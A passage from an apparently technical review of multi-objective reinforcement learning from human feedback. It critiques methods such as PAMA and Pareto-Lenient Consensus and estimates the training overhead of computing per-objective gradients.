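This minimization has a closed-form solution. A weighted average of the advantages can take any value between the smallest and the largest, and the minimum is the value in that range closest to zero. Since no advantage is negative, that value is the smallest advantage. PAMA applies this to each token, so it makes a token more likely only if the token's advantage is positive on every objective, and how strongly it does so depends on the smallest advantage.

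This rule discards a lot of information. If the objectives were independent and half of all advantages were positive, then with two objectives a quarter of the tokens would contribute, and with ten, about one in a thousand would. PAMA also never makes bad text less likely, even when its advantage is negative for every objective.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point if the gradients change smoothly, the learning rate is small enough, and the rewards are bounded. But the proof also treats the policy as a single number with one gradient vector, so every objective's gradient is a multiple of that vector. With the negative advantages removed, these multiples are all non-negative and the gradients can't conflict, so the theorem covers only a case in which the objectives agree.

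The experiments trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) to write longer responses while improving in sentiment, humour or harmlessness. PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum and a version of MGDA on all three models. But that version of MGDA also computed its weights from advantages, so PAMA was never compared with a method that computes them from full gradients. It also kept the negative advantages, which PAMA drops, so PAMA's lead could come from dropping them rather than from its weights. Each method was run only once on the two larger models.

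Lu and colleagues got poor results when they reimplemented PAMA. Their version may have differed from the original in ways that matter, but PAMA's rule is also a plausible cause. The model's responses had to be correct, short and clearly reasoned, and few responses may be better than average on all three.

### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, take the opposite view of conflict. They argue that methods which never let an objective get worse can stop too early, when a temporary loss on one objective would have led to larger gains on the others. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), therefore reduces an objective's negative advantage on a token when the other objectives together favour that token. It multiplies the negative advantage by

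$$m = \frac{2}{1+e^{S/\tau}}$$

where S is a weighted sum of the other objectives' advantages and τ controls how sharply the multiplier falls. If S is zero, m is 1 and nothing changes. If S is large, m is close to zero and the objection hardly counts. The program then adds up the weighted advantages and runs a single backward pass, so PLC does avoid separate passes.

The next table gives the multiplier that each method would apply to a token's gradient. It assumes two objectives, τ = 0.5, and weights of one half for the plain sum and PLC.

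| Advantages | Plain sum | PAMA | PLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| +1 and −0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| −1 and −0.4 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 |

When the objectives disagree about a token, PAMA ignores the token and PLC makes it much more likely than the plain sum would. Neither method checks whether the objectives' gradients conflict.

Tan and colleagues compared PLC with GAPO on Llama-3.1-8B, with DeepSeek-V3.2 judging the responses on a scale from 0 to 10. PLC scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. PLC also scored higher on both reward models. When Tan and colleagues removed the multiplier, which leaves an ordinary weighted sum, training levelled off at clearly lower rewards.

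A test of different values of τ casts some doubt on these results. The sum of the humour and helpfulness scores was 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 2.72 at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. This irregular pattern suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, and the reported spreads cover only variation between test prompts. The listed experimental settings include τ = 0.5, which gave the lowest sum.

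The convergence proof for PLC also assumes that advantages shrink as training approaches its end point. GRPO rescales the advantages within every group, which keeps them about the same size throughout training, so the proof wouldn't apply to a GRPO version.

### Computing gradients less often

Before anyone applied these methods to language models, researchers in supervised multi-task learning had found other ways to save time. One, used with CAGrad, was to sample a subset of the tasks at each step and compute separate gradients only for those. An RLHF run could do the same and combine all the remaining objectives into one further gradient. With eight objectives and two sampled at each step, it would need three gradients instead of eight. For an update share of 20 per cent and a shared forward pass, this reduces the overhead from 93 to 27 per cent. The saving grows with the number of objectives,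 so it is small for the two or three that most RLHF runs use.

Nash-MTL can recompute its weights every few steps and reuse them in between. Because one pass can apply known weights, the steps in between take no longer than scalarised ones. If the program refreshes the weights every r steps and builds that step's update from the separate gradients, the average overhead is

$$\frac{(K-1)\,f\,u}{r}$$

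The table assumes a shared forward pass and, for RLHF, an update share of 20 per cent.

| Objectives | RLHF, every step | RLHF, every ten steps | Supervised, every step | Supervised, every ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 1.3% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 40% | 4% | 200% | 20% |
| 8 | 93% | 9.3% | 467% | 47% |

In the *SAW* timings, the slow implementation of gradient-based weights added 159 to 189 per cent to training time. Computing the weights only every ten steps would reduce that to 16 to 19 per cent. It wouldn't lower peak memory, because all the gradients must still fit in memory each time the weights are computed.

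Old weights may no longer suit the model, because MGDA's guarantee that a small step improves every objective applies only to the gradients used to compute the weights. A run of 480 steps would have 48 refreshes, which may be enough if the balance between objectives changes slowly. Weights from a single batch are also noisy, so an average over several refreshes could be more reliable than fresh weights.

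### Measuring progress instead

FAMO does not compute a separate gradient for each task. After each update, it measures how much each loss has fallen and gives more weight to the tasks whose losses have fallen least relative to their size. This works because moving the parameters by a small step $\eta d$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $d$ the direction, changes loss $k$ by about $\eta\, g_k\cdot d$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of that loss. The change in the loss, divided by $\eta$, therefore estimates $g_k\cdot d$ without computing $g_k$.

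FAMO doesn't transfer directly to RLHF, because it uses the logarithm of each loss. In GRPO the advantages in each group add up to zero, so the policy loss starts near zero whatever the quality of the responses. In their work on MOC, He et al. make the related point that the loss in reinforcement learning doesn't measure how well the model performs. Average rewards do measure performance, but they also vary with the prompts in each batch.

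A program could instead measure how the update changes the probabilities of the responses it has just used. For a small step,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t^k\,\big(\log\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big] \approx \eta\, g_k\cdot d$$

One forward pass after the update gives this number for every objective, because only the advantages differ between objectives. The pass takes 2P operations per token, a third of an ordinary update. If the update takes 20 per cent of the step's time, the pass adds about 7 per cent to the step, however many objectives there are. If the program trains on each batch several times, the next forward pass already computes the new probabilities, so the measurement takes almost no extra time.

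Comparing each objective's loss before and after an update would show which objectives the update helped or harmed, including any effect of the optimiser on the update's direction. It wouldn't give the lengths of the gradients or the angles between them, so it can't replace the calculations in MGDA or PCGrad. A method could still use it to raise the weight of an objective that is falling behind.

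### Are full gradients really prohibitive?

Arguments for these shortcuts often start from the claim that full gradients are infeasible for large language models. He and Maghsudi give the example of ten objectives and 10 billion parameters, for which $n^2d$ is $10^{12}$ operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish these in 2.5 milliseconds. The $10^{12}$ figure counts only the inner products between gradients. The backward passes that produce the gradients take far longer, and PAMA's comparison of $O(n^2d)$ with $O(n)$ omits them.

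Memory is a more serious obstacle. Ten gradients for a model of that size occupy 200 GB in bfloat16, far more than one GPU holds. But the 7-billion-parameter experiments with MOC and PAMA trained only rank-64 adapters. Even with adapters on every weight matrix, that comes to about 160 million parameters, and ten gradients would take about 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB.

Full gradients have also proved workable in practice. *ORPG* used them for every update of a 4-billion-parameter model, with an estimated overhead of 52 to 67 per cent in the maths run.

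The evidence that full gradients produce better models is weaker. ORPG beat a plain sum on helpfulness and safety, but its gain came almost entirely from adjusting the gradients' lengths, and GAPO with p = 1 also depends only on lengths. SAW matched or slightly beat gradient-based weights while adding 1 to 3 per cent to the step, and PLC beat GAPO without computing any separate gradients. Nash-MTL's results with feature-level gradients do favor full gradients, but they come from supervised training. None of these studies compares full gradients, last-layer gradients and advantage-based weights in the same RLHF run with the same training time.

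If gradient lengths account for most of the benefit, a program needs only the K lengths and can probably measure them occasionally instead of at every step. ORPG's helpfulness and safety runs needed one extra gradient per update, which would add an estimated 26 to 33 per cent to training time at the speeds of the maths run. Measuring the lengths every ten steps and using them as fixed weights in between would reduce that to about 3 per cent.
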